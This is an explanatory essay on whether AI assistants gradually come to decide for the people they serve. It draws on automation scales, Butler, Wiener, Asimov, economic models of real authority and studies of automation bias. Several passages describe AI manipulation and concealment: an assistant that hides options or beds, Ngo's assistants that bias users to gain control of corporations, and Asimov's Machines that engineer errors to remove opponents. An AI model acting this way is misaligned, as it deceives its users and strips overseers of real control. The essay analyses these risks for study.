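# Whether AI built to assist people could come to decide for them: the argument that assistance drifts into control

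## The claim and the terms it needs

Organisations often introduce artificial intelligence (AI) systems as aids. The systems sort, summarise, forecast and recommend, and a person decides. The argument that assistance drifts into control is the claim that AI systems introduced only for support can gradually take over decisions, first operational and later strategic. Drift here means a shift of decisions from people to AI through many small steps, none of which anyone intended as a transfer of control. Versions of the idea are older than the computer, and some AI safety researchers now treat it as one of the ways people could lose control of their future.

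In an imaginary hospital with too few beds, a bed manager decides every morning which patients go to which ward. The hospital buys an AI assistant that drafts the day's schedule, and the manager reads the draft, moves a few patients and issues the schedule. This is assistance, meaning that the AI supplies information, options or labour while a person makes the decision.

The software's draft schedules are good. Within a year the manager changes almost nothing and has stopped reading them closely, and eventually the hospital lets the software publish the schedule itself at six each morning. This is substitution, because the AI's output now settles the decision, whether or not a person still signs. By that definition, substitution began when the manager stopped reading closely, before the hospital changed any setting.

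The hospital's board then divides next year's money among the wards, partly by how full each one was. Because the assistant has been favouring patients who recover and leave quickly, the short-stay surgical ward looks busy and the geriatric ward looks half empty. The board cuts the geriatric ward's budget, although nobody asked the assistant about budgets. Assigning a bed is an operational decision, a choice about how to carry out a goal that is already set. Funding one ward at the expense of another is a strategic decision, a choice about which goals to pursue, what to give up for them and when to stop. The distinction is less sharp than these definitions suggest, since several thousand operational decisions together produced the figures behind the strategic one.

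The bed manager and the hospital board still hold formal authority, the recognised right to make the decision. But real authority, which is effective control over what is decided, regardless of who holds the formal right, has moved. Evidence that the bed manager has lost influence doesn't show that the AI has gained it, because other people may hold the control. If the supplier chose the rule that favours quick recoveries, or a finance director asked for it, much of the control lies with the supplier or the director, and the software only carries out the rule.

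### Levels of automation

Engineers have long had terms for the stages between a tool that offers options and a machine that acts without human approval. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and proposed a ten-level scale of automation. The scale follows in its later, better-known wording, with the hospital added as an illustration.

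| Level | What the computer does | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The manager fills in the schedule by hand |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | It lists every free bed for each patient |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It shows the three most suitable beds |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It proposes one bed |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It issues the schedule once the manager clicks "approve" |
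| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It issues the schedule at six unless the manager objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It issues the schedule and sends the manager a copy |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The manager can look the schedule up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | It reports the cases that it rates as unusual |
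| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | The manager has no part in the schedule |

The important difference between levels 5 and 6 is that if a manager does nothing, the schedule does not go ahead at level 5 but does at level 6.

A single scale, however, can't show that some parts of a task are more automated than others. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and let each have its own level of automation. A hospital could automate almost all the gathering and analysis of bed data and leave every choice to the manager. Such a system would rank low on a scale of who acts, yet everything the manager knew about the wards would come from it. They also warned that automation "does not merely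 supplant but changes human activity". A manager who used to write schedules and now approves them is doing a different job.

Newer scales for AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks for a user, start from the user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, has five levels. The user is in turn an operator who directs everything, a collaborator who shares the planning and the work, a consultant whom the agent asks for expertise and preferences, an approver whom it contacts only for risky or blocked steps, and an observer who can read the logs and press an emergency off switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these levels to sort a company's own agents by risk, with heavier controls at the higher ones. The "consultant" in Feng's scale is the user, and the agent leads, whereas an older scale by Morris and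 colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares with Feng's, uses the word for an AI that contributes only when a person calls on it. The Morris scale's "collaborator" level includes coordinating goals as well as tasks, so an AI at that level has begun to take part in strategic decisions while still an equal partner.

All these scales describe how a system is designed, so they don't capture drift, which happens in use. If the bed manager approves every schedule unread, the hospital is using a level 5 system as if it were level 7. Feng and colleagues list preventing "meaningless approvals" among the open questions for their approver level.

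### Butler, Wiener and Asimov

The English writer Samuel Butler applied the theory of evolution to machinery, at least half in jest, in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, dated 13 June 1863. In his account, machines improve from one generation to the next because people keep the ones that serve them best, so usefulness to people plays the role that natural selection plays among animals. People build better engines for their own reasons, more of them spend their lives tending engines, and the machines gain ground "day by day". This is already drift in the full sense, because nobody in the process intends machines to become supreme.

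Butler expected people to live comfortably under the machines, as well treated as horses and dogs, so their contentment would not show that they were in charge. He called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, then "the mischief is already done". By this test, people are in control only if they could in practice stop using machines. The test is too strict, because a city cannot do without its sewers, but they do not govern it. The argument has to show both that people depend on machines and that machines have some influence over their choices.

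Nine years later Butler expanded the letter into "The Book of the Machines", part of *Erewhon*, his satirical novel about an imaginary country. In this treatise, an Erewhonian scholar argues that a servant can turn into a master by steps too small to notice, and that by then people would suffer terribly if they stopped serving the machines. The treatise persuades the Erewhonians to destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years. But Butler also drew on a second newspaper article of his to give the scholar an opponent, who sees machines as extra limbs. He argues that a spade lengthens a man's arm, which makes the man more powerful without making him anyone's servant. The two Erewhonians disagree about whether a capable tool extends its user's control or replaces it, and people who argue about AI assistants still disagree on the same point.

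Butler did not explain how people who wished to keep control would lose it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) offered several explanations in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He disputed the common belief that people can always interfere with a machine because nothing comes out of it except what they have put in. His counterexample was the checkers programs of his day, which learned from their own games and after 10 to 20 hours could beat the person who had programmed them. His main point was that people may be able in principle to understand everything a machine does and still understand it too late. He compared them to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he gets no signals about his body's position. An off switch is therefore of little use if people do not know when to press it. In Wiener's example, the owner of a bottle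 factory programmed for maximum output goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Two other passages in the essay apply to assistants. In one, Wiener wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. Many clever Greek slaves, he wrote, must have directed the actions of duller Roman masters. The intelligence that makes an assistant useful also lets it direct the person it serves. In the other passage, Wiener described levels of decisions, with tactics at the bottom, then strategy, then the considerations that should shape strategy. He thought the human brain would remain better at some level for a long time, though that level might shift "upwards and upwards". The modern claim follows the same order, with AI taking over operational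 decisions first and strategic ones later. Wiener did not prove that this shift would eventually leave people with nothing to decide.

Ten years before that essay, Isaac Asimov (1950) had imagined the end state in "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot*. Four great computers, the Machines, advise the four regions of the world on their economies. They cannot enforce their advice, but people follow it because it is good, and no one can check the calculations any longer. When small errors appear (too much steel, a canal two months late), the world's chief official, Stephen Byerley, suspects that executives who belong to an anti-Machine society are ignoring the advice, and he plans to outlaw the society. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that disobedience makes no difference. Each time an executive ignores the advice, the Machine takes that into account and adjusts its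 next answer so that the executive's disobedience produces the result it wanted. The Machines caused the errors deliberately, and the errors have cost the society's members their influential posts. The Machines did this because they must protect humanity and have concluded that humanity needs them.

People in the story hold all the formal authority, and they can and do say no, but the Machines hold all the real authority. Asimov shows that people's refusals are weak evidence that they are in control if the adviser has allowed for them. One regional official takes the opposite view, calling the Machine a tool that still needs people to think of the right questions. The official points out that no Machine can grade cotton, because the buyers who do it by touch cannot explain what they are feeling for. When Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future, Calvin replies that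 it never had one, because it was always at the mercy of economic forces, the climate and war. Her reply is glib, but it raises a real difficulty, since a loss of control has to be measured against the control people had before, which was never complete. The story is not evidence about real machines, because Asimov made its Machines unable to err.

### The argument premise by premise

Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart put the modern argument in a form that a reader can check step by step, in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024). AI Impacts is a research project that collects arguments about the future of AI, and "x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. The argument has five premises:

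1. AI systems will become much more competent than people at making decisions.
2. Most decisions will therefore go to AI systems, wherever competence matters.
3. AI systems will also often be able to make decisions that nobody meant to give them, because their skill will let them manipulate situations.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, people will lose control of the future.
5. If people do not control the future, it will be bad by human values.

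Premise 1 is an empirical forecast about technology. AI Impacts counts better thinking, lower cost or greater speed as superiority, so the premise is easier to satisfy than it first appears. For example, a hospital might hand its bed schedule to software that plans slightly worse than the manager but costs almost nothing and answers in a second.

The second premise is also empirical, but it is about institutions. It depends heavily on the word "therefore", which implies that greater competence leads institutions to hand over decisions. A hospital can know that software schedules better than its staff and still leave the decision to a person, because the law or an insurer requires it or because patients want someone to complain to. Whether competence does shift decisions to software has to be observed, and the answer may differ between a bed schedule and a budget.

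Premise 3 is an empirical claim about the behaviour of AI systems, and as worded it concerns what they are able to do. For decisions to pass from people to an AI in this way, the AI would also need some disposition to use that ability, and the five premises include no separate argument that it would have one.

Premise 4 is different because it is conceptual, and more data about AI will not settle it without an account of what control is. Two people could agree on exactly which decisions AI systems make and still disagree about whether humanity had lost control, because they meant different things by the word. Counting decisions is clearly not enough. The bed software makes hundreds of choices a day and the hospital's board perhaps a dozen a year, but nobody would infer from the numbers alone that the software runs the hospital.

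The main counterargument that AI Impacts records applies here. It is that people already own software far superior to them at its task, which makes many "decisions" in carrying out their will, and they do not generally seem to be disempowered by it. Butler's second Erewhonian would have agreed. A defender could reply that existing software has mostly worked within goals that people set and could revise, so experience with it is little evidence about software that also shapes the goals. AI Impacts also lists researchers who probably endorse the argument, including Paul Christiano, but the passage it quotes from him is more cautious than premise 4. Christiano wrote in 2014 that it becomes increasingly difficult for people to control events "directly" once machines do nearly all productive work, including management and investment. Shareholders do not control a company directly either, so a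 workable test for telling delegation from loss of control has to specify what indirect control requires.

Premise 5 combines a prediction with a value judgement, and the claim about drift does not depend on it. Someone could accept that assistants will come to govern but welcome that outcome. In Butler's example of well-kept horses and Asimov's of peaceful regions, premise 4 holds, but premise 5 is at least open to doubt.

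### Two routes

Premises 2 and 3 describe two ways AI could come to decide for people. Either people hand decisions over, or the AI takes them. The argument needs only one of these premises.

The imaginary hospital followed the route of handing over. The staff had ordinary reasons for every step: the manager was busy, the drafts were good, and the board wanted a number. The software did what it was built to do. Suppose instead that the software scores well when nobody disturbs its schedule, and that it begins to leave free beds off the manager's list so that she cannot move patients into them. That would be taking, because nobody gave the software that decision. Only taking requires an AI with aims of its own, meaning aims beyond what its users asked for or would accept. Such aims need not be hostile or selfish. Asimov's Machines, for example, protected their position for the sake of the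 job people had given them.

An objection to one route therefore does not answer the other. Proof that AI systems have no wish to rule would answer premise 3, but the bed manager would still give approvals without reading. Showing that hospitals review every schedule carefully would answer premise 2, but would be little comfort if the software chose what the reviewers saw. Evidence about handing over comes from how people and organisations behave, while evidence about taking comes from tests of the AI systems themselves.

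Much of the recent literature on gradual change concerns handing over. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and as caused by many interacting systems, with no single agent or defining event. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that human influence over society's main systems could erode without hostile AI or a sudden leap in capability. These accounts still rely on premise 1 continuing to come true. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as an assumption they share.

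That critique follows the usual contrast between gradual and sudden loss of control, which is easy to confuse with the contrast between handing over decisions and having them taken. An AI can take decisions gradually and in secret, and a government can hand over many at once. Both can also happen together. In a passage that AI Impacts quotes, the researcher Richard Ngo describes AI personal assistants that give their users biased information and manipulate their emotions, while the users delegate more and more important tasks to them, until the assistants effectively control large corporations. The users in that scenario hand over the decisions themselves, but on advice from the assistants that gain control.

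## How an adviser gains real authority

Economists have a model of how human subordinates gain control through their advice, without any right to decide. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) started from cases where people have the right to say no but seldom use it. Shareholders have little control over their board of directors, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp whatever their divisions propose. Aghion and Tirole argue that this happens because real authority goes to whoever knows the options, as long as the two sides' aims are not too far apart.

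### The model

A principal has formal authority over a decision, and an agent, here called the adviser, investigates on her behalf. They can carry out one of several projects, or none. At the start all the projects look alike, and at least one is so bad that a person who can't tell them apart would rather do nothing than pick at random. Four quantities describe the situation:

- E is the probability that the principal learns what every project is worth. Otherwise she learns nothing. A higher E takes more of her time and effort, at a cost g(E).
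- e is the probability that the adviser learns what every project is worth.
- B is the benefit to the principal of her own best project.
- α is the fraction of B that she gets, on average, from the project the adviser likes best. It lies between 0 and 1, and at 1 the adviser always picks what she would have picked.

If the principal has learned the options, she chooses her own best project, whatever the adviser recommends. If only the adviser has learned them, she approves its recommendation, because a fraction of B is better than nothing and a guess is worse than nothing. If neither has learned them, no project goes ahead. Her expected payoff is therefore

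EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E).

The adviser's recommendation settles the matter when the adviser is informed and the principal is not, which happens with probability (1 − E)e. This is a measure of its real authority. The principal raises E until a little more investigation would cost as much as it brings in, which is the point where

(1 − αe)B = g′(E).

The left-hand side shrinks as α or e rises, so the principal investigates less when the adviser knows more and when its aims are closer to hers. In the model, she is perfectly rational, free of automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough independent checking), and able to overrule the adviser at any time. She still loses real authority because checking a good adviser is a poor use of her time.

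### What a better adviser does to the principal

A simplified case shows how large the effect can be. Let e be fixed and B equal 1, and let investigating reduce the principal's payoff by E²/2. The principal's best choice is then E = 1 − αe. Suppose the bed manager believes α is 0.9 and an upgrade raises her software's e from 0.2 to 0.9.

| | Before the upgrade (e = 0.2) | After the upgrade (e = 0.9) |
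|---|---|---|
| Chance that the manager learns the options herself (E) | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| Software's real authority, (1 − E)e | 4% | 73% |
| Manager's payoff if α really is 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Manager's payoff if α is really 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.39 |

The software's real authority rises from about 4% to 73%, although the hospital has not changed its rules about who decides. If the manager has judged α correctly, she is much better off. Anyone who considers every transfer of real authority harmful has to explain why she should refuse this one.

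If α is actually 0.3, the same upgrade hurts her. She still cuts her own investigation, E, to 0.19, because that choice depends on what she believes α to be, and she then approves many schedules that serve her badly. Her payoff is 0.39, lower than the 0.50 she would get with no adviser. If she had known the true α, she would have kept E at 0.73 and received 0.54. The damage therefore comes from her misjudging α, since an adviser whose aims differ from hers is still of some use to her if she knows that they differ.

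In this simplified case, the manager benefits from the adviser as long as the true α is more than half her estimate, which leaves her a fairly wide margin for error. If she believes α is 0.9, for example, she still gains when it is actually 0.5. If the true α is less than half her estimate, every improvement in the adviser's information makes her worse off.

A manager who trusts her adviser too much might discover her mistake. In the simplest version of the model, α is the probability that both sides prefer the same project. If her E is 0.19, she learns the options for about one schedule in five, and if α is really 0.3, she will disagree with 70% of the proposals in those cases. With a schedule every morning, she would notice within weeks. A hospital board that divides the budget once a year and waits several years for the results might not notice for a decade. Misplaced trust should therefore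 last longer in strategic decisions than in operational ones, and longest where the principal has to check the advice against figures that the adviser supplied.

Aghion and Tirole identify several other conditions, including overload, that shift real authority without changing formal rights. If the manager has ten wards, each with its own assistant, and must divide her limited attention among them, her E for each ward falls to a tenth of what it was. In the simplified case, an assistant with an e of only 0.2 then has 18% of the real authority over its ward instead of 4%, and one with an e of 0.9 has 88%. Urgency also gives the adviser more real authority, because each hour of checking delays the benefit. Aghion and Tirole prove that the principal investigates less when the opportunity is short-lived, and that she doesn't investigate at all if she trusts the adviser enough. When several principals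 share the benefit, each may also leave the checking to the others.

A superior may also interfere little on purpose, leaving small matters alone to keep her subordinates motivated. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping, because she knows what she is allowing.

Formal authority can still be useful to a principal who knows nothing. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case in which one of the serious projects would harm her. She can then refuse to sign until the adviser gives her evidence that rules out the harmful project. This works only if she can verify the evidence.

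### When to stop asking and hand over the decision

So far the principal has kept her formal authority. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) compared a principal who asks a better-informed agent for advice with one who lets the agent decide. He showed that the principal does better by delegating the decision unless the conflict between their aims is large relative to her uncertainty.

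An adviser with different aims has reason to distort its advice. Suppose an assistant knows how many beds a ward needs but always wants two more than the board does. If it decides, the ward gets two beds too many. If it only advises, it will inflate the number, the board will learn to discount it, and the assistant will inflate it further. Eventually the board can believe only vague statements such as "a lot" or "a few", and acting on those may miss the right number by much more than two. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) likewise explains Dessein's result by arguing that distorted advice does more harm than letting a biased adviser decide.

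Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. This challenges the view that a human veto is the natural safeguard, but Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, showed that the result does not hold in another reasonable model. In a model by the economists Deimen and Szalay, advising and deciding lead to the same outcome, so the informed party gets its way whoever has the formal right to decide.

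People seem more reluctant to give up decisions than Dessein's theory recommends. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof ran a laboratory experiment in which a manager chose among three projects and only a worker knew which of four situations they were in. The two wanted the same project in three of the situations and disagreed in the fourth. Managers often kept the decision and relied on the worker's message, and their choice between asking and delegating did not clearly depend on how well the two sides' interests matched. When they delegated, they let the worker choose from fewer projects if conflict was more likely. The advice was also better than simple theory predicts, because workers mostly told the truth unless the two sides actually disagreed. Since the workers were human, the experiment is evidence about how willingly people delegate but offers little evidence about how truthfully an AI would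 advise.

Dessein's reason for giving an adviser the decision is that the adviser would otherwise distort what it knows. That reason doesn't apply to an AI assistant that reports candidly. But a candid assistant can still gain real authority in Aghion and Tirole's model, where the principal approves a recommendation because investigating for herself would take too much effort.

### Weber's officials

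The German sociologist Max Weber described the same imbalance in government a century ago, and Aghion and Tirole built on his account. In his view, a political master, whether a king, a parliament or a whole people, faces trained officials as an amateur faces experts. He thought officials had power because they knew things their masters did not. Being indispensable to the state was not enough, since slave economies could not do without slaves either, and the slaves did not rule.

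Weber added that officials work to keep it that way. In a passage translated in *Weber* (Harper's, 2009), he said that bureaucracy invented the official secret, and that officials resist a parliament's attempts to get information from its own experts because they prefer a parliament that is badly informed and therefore powerless. In the model's terms, officials make it harder for the principal to learn the options.

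He also thought that an absolute monarch was in some ways weaker than a constitutional one, because the absolute monarch heard only from officials, while the constitutional king also learned from public criticism. Some rulers set up councils in which experts had to argue against one another, so that no single expert could steer the decision. On this account, a ruler's control over officials depends more on independent sources of information than on formal power.

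### Choosing freely from a shortened list

An adviser can influence a decision by choosing which options reach the person who decides, even if that person rejects its recommendation. This is called agenda control. Suppose the imaginary hospital needs twenty more beds for the winter. It could postpone planned operations, send patients home early with visiting nurses, rent a ward from a private clinic or turn the day room into a ward. The assistant's training rewarded it for the number of patients treated, so it leaves out postponing operations, presents the other three options and recommends the clinic. The manager reads everything, asks for more figures, rejects the clinic and chooses the visiting nurses. She would have postponed the operations if the assistant had included that option.

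Nobody pressed her, and she even overruled the assistant, so anyone reading a record of her decisions would think she was in charge. Checking the plans more closely would not have helped, because she could have verified every figure in all three without learning that a fourth existed. She would have had to search for options herself, which is the work she bought the assistant to avoid. An assistant that narrows the options is only at level 3 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, below the levels at which the computer acts.

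Agenda control has limits, but it gives an assistant more power as the list of options gets shorter. Suppose the manager ranks her four options in this order: postponing operations, the nurses, the clinic, the day room. If the assistant can remove just one option, it can only move her from her first choice to her second. If it can show her just two and knows her preferences, it can lead her to any option except her last choice.

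In Aghion and Tirole's model, the adviser chooses which of its findings to pass on. It gains from informing the principal only if β, the share of its own best outcome that it gets when the principal chooses, is greater than e, which measures how well informed the adviser is. A very well-informed adviser whose aims differ from the principal's therefore has the most reason to keep quiet. This reasoning applies only to an adviser that cares about the outcome. An assistant without aims of its own could still drop an option because a programmer set a cost limit, or because its training made some kinds of proposal unlikely.

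### Recommendations that the supplier has ruled out

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, studied how alignment training limits the advice an AI model can give. This training adjusts a model towards chosen values, such as safety and honesty. Companies that sell AI models usually train them this way, and customers can write instructions for the model but can't undo the training. Park calls the range of recommendations the model can still realistically produce its "behavioural feasible set".

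Park describes the limit mathematically. Let p be the probability that a model recommends option B when the question is neutrally worded. A change of context can shift that probability only by a limited amount, which Park measures as a statistical distance between the old and new probabilities (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in units called nats). To make the model favour option A instead, the context has to push the probability of B below one half, which takes a shift of more than ½ ln[1/(4p(1 − p))]. This threshold is 0.51 nats if p is 0.90, 1.61 if p is 0.99 and 2.76 if p is 0.999, so the recommendation of a model that starts out almost certain is very hard to reverse.

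Park tested four models on 20 business dilemmas, each with two defensible options. In one, tests at a food plant show contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing and monitor it (option A) or halt production and look for the source (option B). In every dilemma, option B fitted the values suppliers say they train for. Park asked each question neutrally and then with three kinds of pressure towards option A, citing a duty to shareholders, a threat of bankruptcy and competition from rivals. He collected 50 answers for each version. A reversal means that a model that had favoured B came to favour A in most of its answers.

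| Model | Dilemmas in which it favoured B at first | Reversals under pressure | Average probability of B, before and under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) | 0.58, then 0.43 |
| The same model after it | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) | 0.92, then 0.82 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) | 1.00, then 0.74 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) | 1.00, then 0.98 |

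The two Llama models differ only in their later training, so comparing them gives good evidence that this training both created the preference for B and made it harder to reverse. Pressure also affected different suppliers' models differently. In dilemmas about harm to third parties, it reversed GPT's recommendation in 78% of cases and Claude's in 11%, but it never reversed either model's recommendation on physical safety or honesty. A company that chooses between these suppliers is therefore also choosing, probably without knowing it, which of its own trade-offs the adviser will reconsider under pressure.

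Park concludes that better prompting cannot solve the problem, but his tests don't establish this. He deliberately kept the prompts simple. The bankruptcy threat was only a couple of sentences long, and a full briefing with documents might have moved the models more. Reversals are also a crude measure. The untrained Llama began close to an even split, so a small change was enough to reverse its recommendation. GPT reversed less often, even though its average probability moved further (by 0.26, against 0.15). A rigid recommendation is not necessarily a bad one, since many companies would want an adviser that insists on halting a contaminated production line. The models were also small and well behind the best available by late 2026.

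In a second experiment, Park gave the two Llama models eight business decisions, such as how to cut costs, and had them rank five groups by priority. The untrained model put shareholders first in 69% of its answers, and the trained model in 28%. The share of answers that put customers first rose from 8% to 42%. Training changed which groups the model favoured but made its priorities hardly more balanced overall, as the total deviation from equal weights fell only from 0.316 to 0.300. If such a model drew up the shortlist for a cost-cutting programme, its ranking of the groups could determine which options the managers saw. But Park tested only the models and did not have people choose from their lists, so the size of that effect on human decisions is unknown.

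The supplier holds most of the real authority in these examples. In what Park calls "stacked delegation", the company delegates its judgement to a system whose limits another company has set. He also suggests that organisations may welcome those limits, because an adviser that always gives the same answer to a contested question can spare managers an argument. Managers would then hand the most political decisions to the machine first. He did not test these conjectures.

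### How well the model fits an AI adviser

Aghion and Tirole wrote about human advisers, who have careers and preferences. An AI needs neither to gain real authority in their model. That authority depends on (1 − E)e, the probability that the adviser is informed and the principal is not, which contains no term for ambition. α, the degree to which their interests align, can fall below 1 because of a badly chosen training target. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) observes that a machine's outputs can also acquire authority through organisational rules, even though the machine holds no position.

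A bigger difference between human and AI advisers is how being overruled affects their effort. A human subordinate whose boss keeps overruling him stops looking for good projects, and in the full model this gives the boss a reason to interfere less or to hand over formal authority. Being overruled does not reduce an AI's effort, so people can check it as often as they like without making it a worse adviser, and they have less reason to delegate to it.

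But people can lose interest too. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the model to an organisation that employs both a person and an AI, where investigating takes effort for the person but not for the AI. The better the AI, the less the person investigates, and the effect is stronger if the AI has the final say. In one worked example, the person working alone always finds a good project. If that project is worth 90% of the organisation's best one, an AI with the final say must find the best project about 89% of the time to be worth having. Below that level, the organisation loses more from the person's inattention than it gains from the AI. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation might sensibly choose a less reliable AI than it could get, to keep its staff alert.

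An AI can also be copied. A single model may advise thousands of hospitals, and if its aims are slightly off, they are off in the same direction everywhere, whereas the biases of a thousand human advisers would partly cancel out. But copying also makes an AI much easier to test than a person. Park could give a model the same dilemma 50 times and then change one sentence, which a finance director would not agree to.

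Tests of this kind weaken the adviser's influence in two ways. They give the principal a better estimate of α before she relies on it, and they can make individual recommendations easier to check. If an audit tool halved the bed manager's cost of checking in the simplified case, her E after the upgrade would double to 0.38 and the software's real authority would fall from 73% to 56%. Audits go out of date when suppliers update their models, so Park advises repeating the tests after each update. If the audit tool is itself an AI, the manager also needs a way to judge the tool.

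Users can set AI models against one another, as Weber's rulers did with their experts. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked whether a person could do well with several advisers if none of them shared her aims. Their example is a doctor with several AI systems, each of which favours the drugs of the company that paid for it. The systems' biases differ, and an average of their aims would match the doctor's own. Collina and colleagues prove that competition can give a user nearly as good a result as one perfectly aligned adviser would, provided some weighted mix of the advisers' aims comes close to hers. In one version of the model, she talks to all of them and learns which action is best, so she gains information as well as a good outcome. In another, she tries each adviser and keeps only the best, which protects her payoff but leaves her dependent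 on a single source.

Rivals also protect against agenda control, because an option disappears only if every adviser leaves it out. Collina and colleagues tested how easily the condition on aims might hold. They had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios in place of a human user, and made up to 100 imperfect advisers by rewording its instructions. The best mix of advisers matched the simulated user considerably better than any single adviser did. But rewordings of one prompt probably differ more randomly than commercial products do. Suppliers that face similar lawsuits and customers may train their models towards similar values, and both commercial models in Park's study initially favoured the same option in all 20 dilemmas. If every supplier's model favours patients who recover quickly, no mix of them will match the aims of a board that also cares about its geriatric ward.

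## How approval stops being review

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal with a good adviser checks less often, but every check she makes is sound. Real people can look at a recommendation and approve it while still missing what is wrong with it. When this happens at the hospital, the bed manager has signed the schedule without properly evaluating it.

### Why attention falls

Psychologists studied this problem in pilots and other operators of automated systems long before people asked chatbots for advice. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and compared two effects that researchers had usually treated separately. Complacency is poor monitoring of a machine that usually works, and it appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for people's attention. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, in which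 people fail to act because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which they follow its wrong advice.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. A busy person has to save attention somewhere, and a machine that has been right a hundred times seems safe to leave unchecked. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so nothing corrects the habit. They also found that both experts and novices are affected, that practice alone does not cure complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Teams are susceptible too, so a hospital could not rely on telling the bed manager to be careful or on giving her a colleague.

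A 2025 trial in Pakistan suggests that training does not fully protect doctors from bad AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the doctors with error-free advice, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. About 70% of each group consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group working without AI, so the gap combines the harm done by bad advice with the loss of good advice.

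People seem to show less automation bias when they have more to gain from checking. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it had experts doing tasks that fitted their work, whereas five of the nine had paid online workers judging matters in which they had no stake or knowledge. Effort also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. Some of what psychologists call bias may therefore be people saving effort, as Aghion and Tirole's principal does.

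But people who do make the effort can still check the wrong things. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, to complete with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made the supplied tests fail in two, and had a silent fault that those tests did not detect in the other two. The researchers had warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functions. The participants repaired 28 of the 71 silent faults. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

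In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the supplied tests, but often their checks could not have revealed the fault. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. Participants produced evidence of that kind in only 35 cases. More cases failed at this step than at any other, because people did not think of the right test. When participants did have the evidence, they recognised the fault in 30 cases and repaired it in 26. Two more repairs came about in other ways.

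More skilled programmers repaired more of the silent faults. Beginners repaired 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If relying on an agent erodes people's programming skill, it would therefore also weaken their review of the agent's work. The overall repair rate of 39% depends on the choice of faults, since rates for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%.

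Dissanayake and colleagues also saw signs that vigilance fades quickly. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. One success may therefore be enough to restore trust. This fits the older research, but the result is only suggestive because just six people were in the second situation.

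### Why people miss rare errors most

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Researchers call this the prevalence effect and have found it in radiology and airport baggage screening. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average, even though the experimenters had told them the proportion in advance.

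Part of the effect is sound reasoning. Let r be the share of items that are faulty. A reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should reject an item only if what she sees is more than

(1 − r)/r

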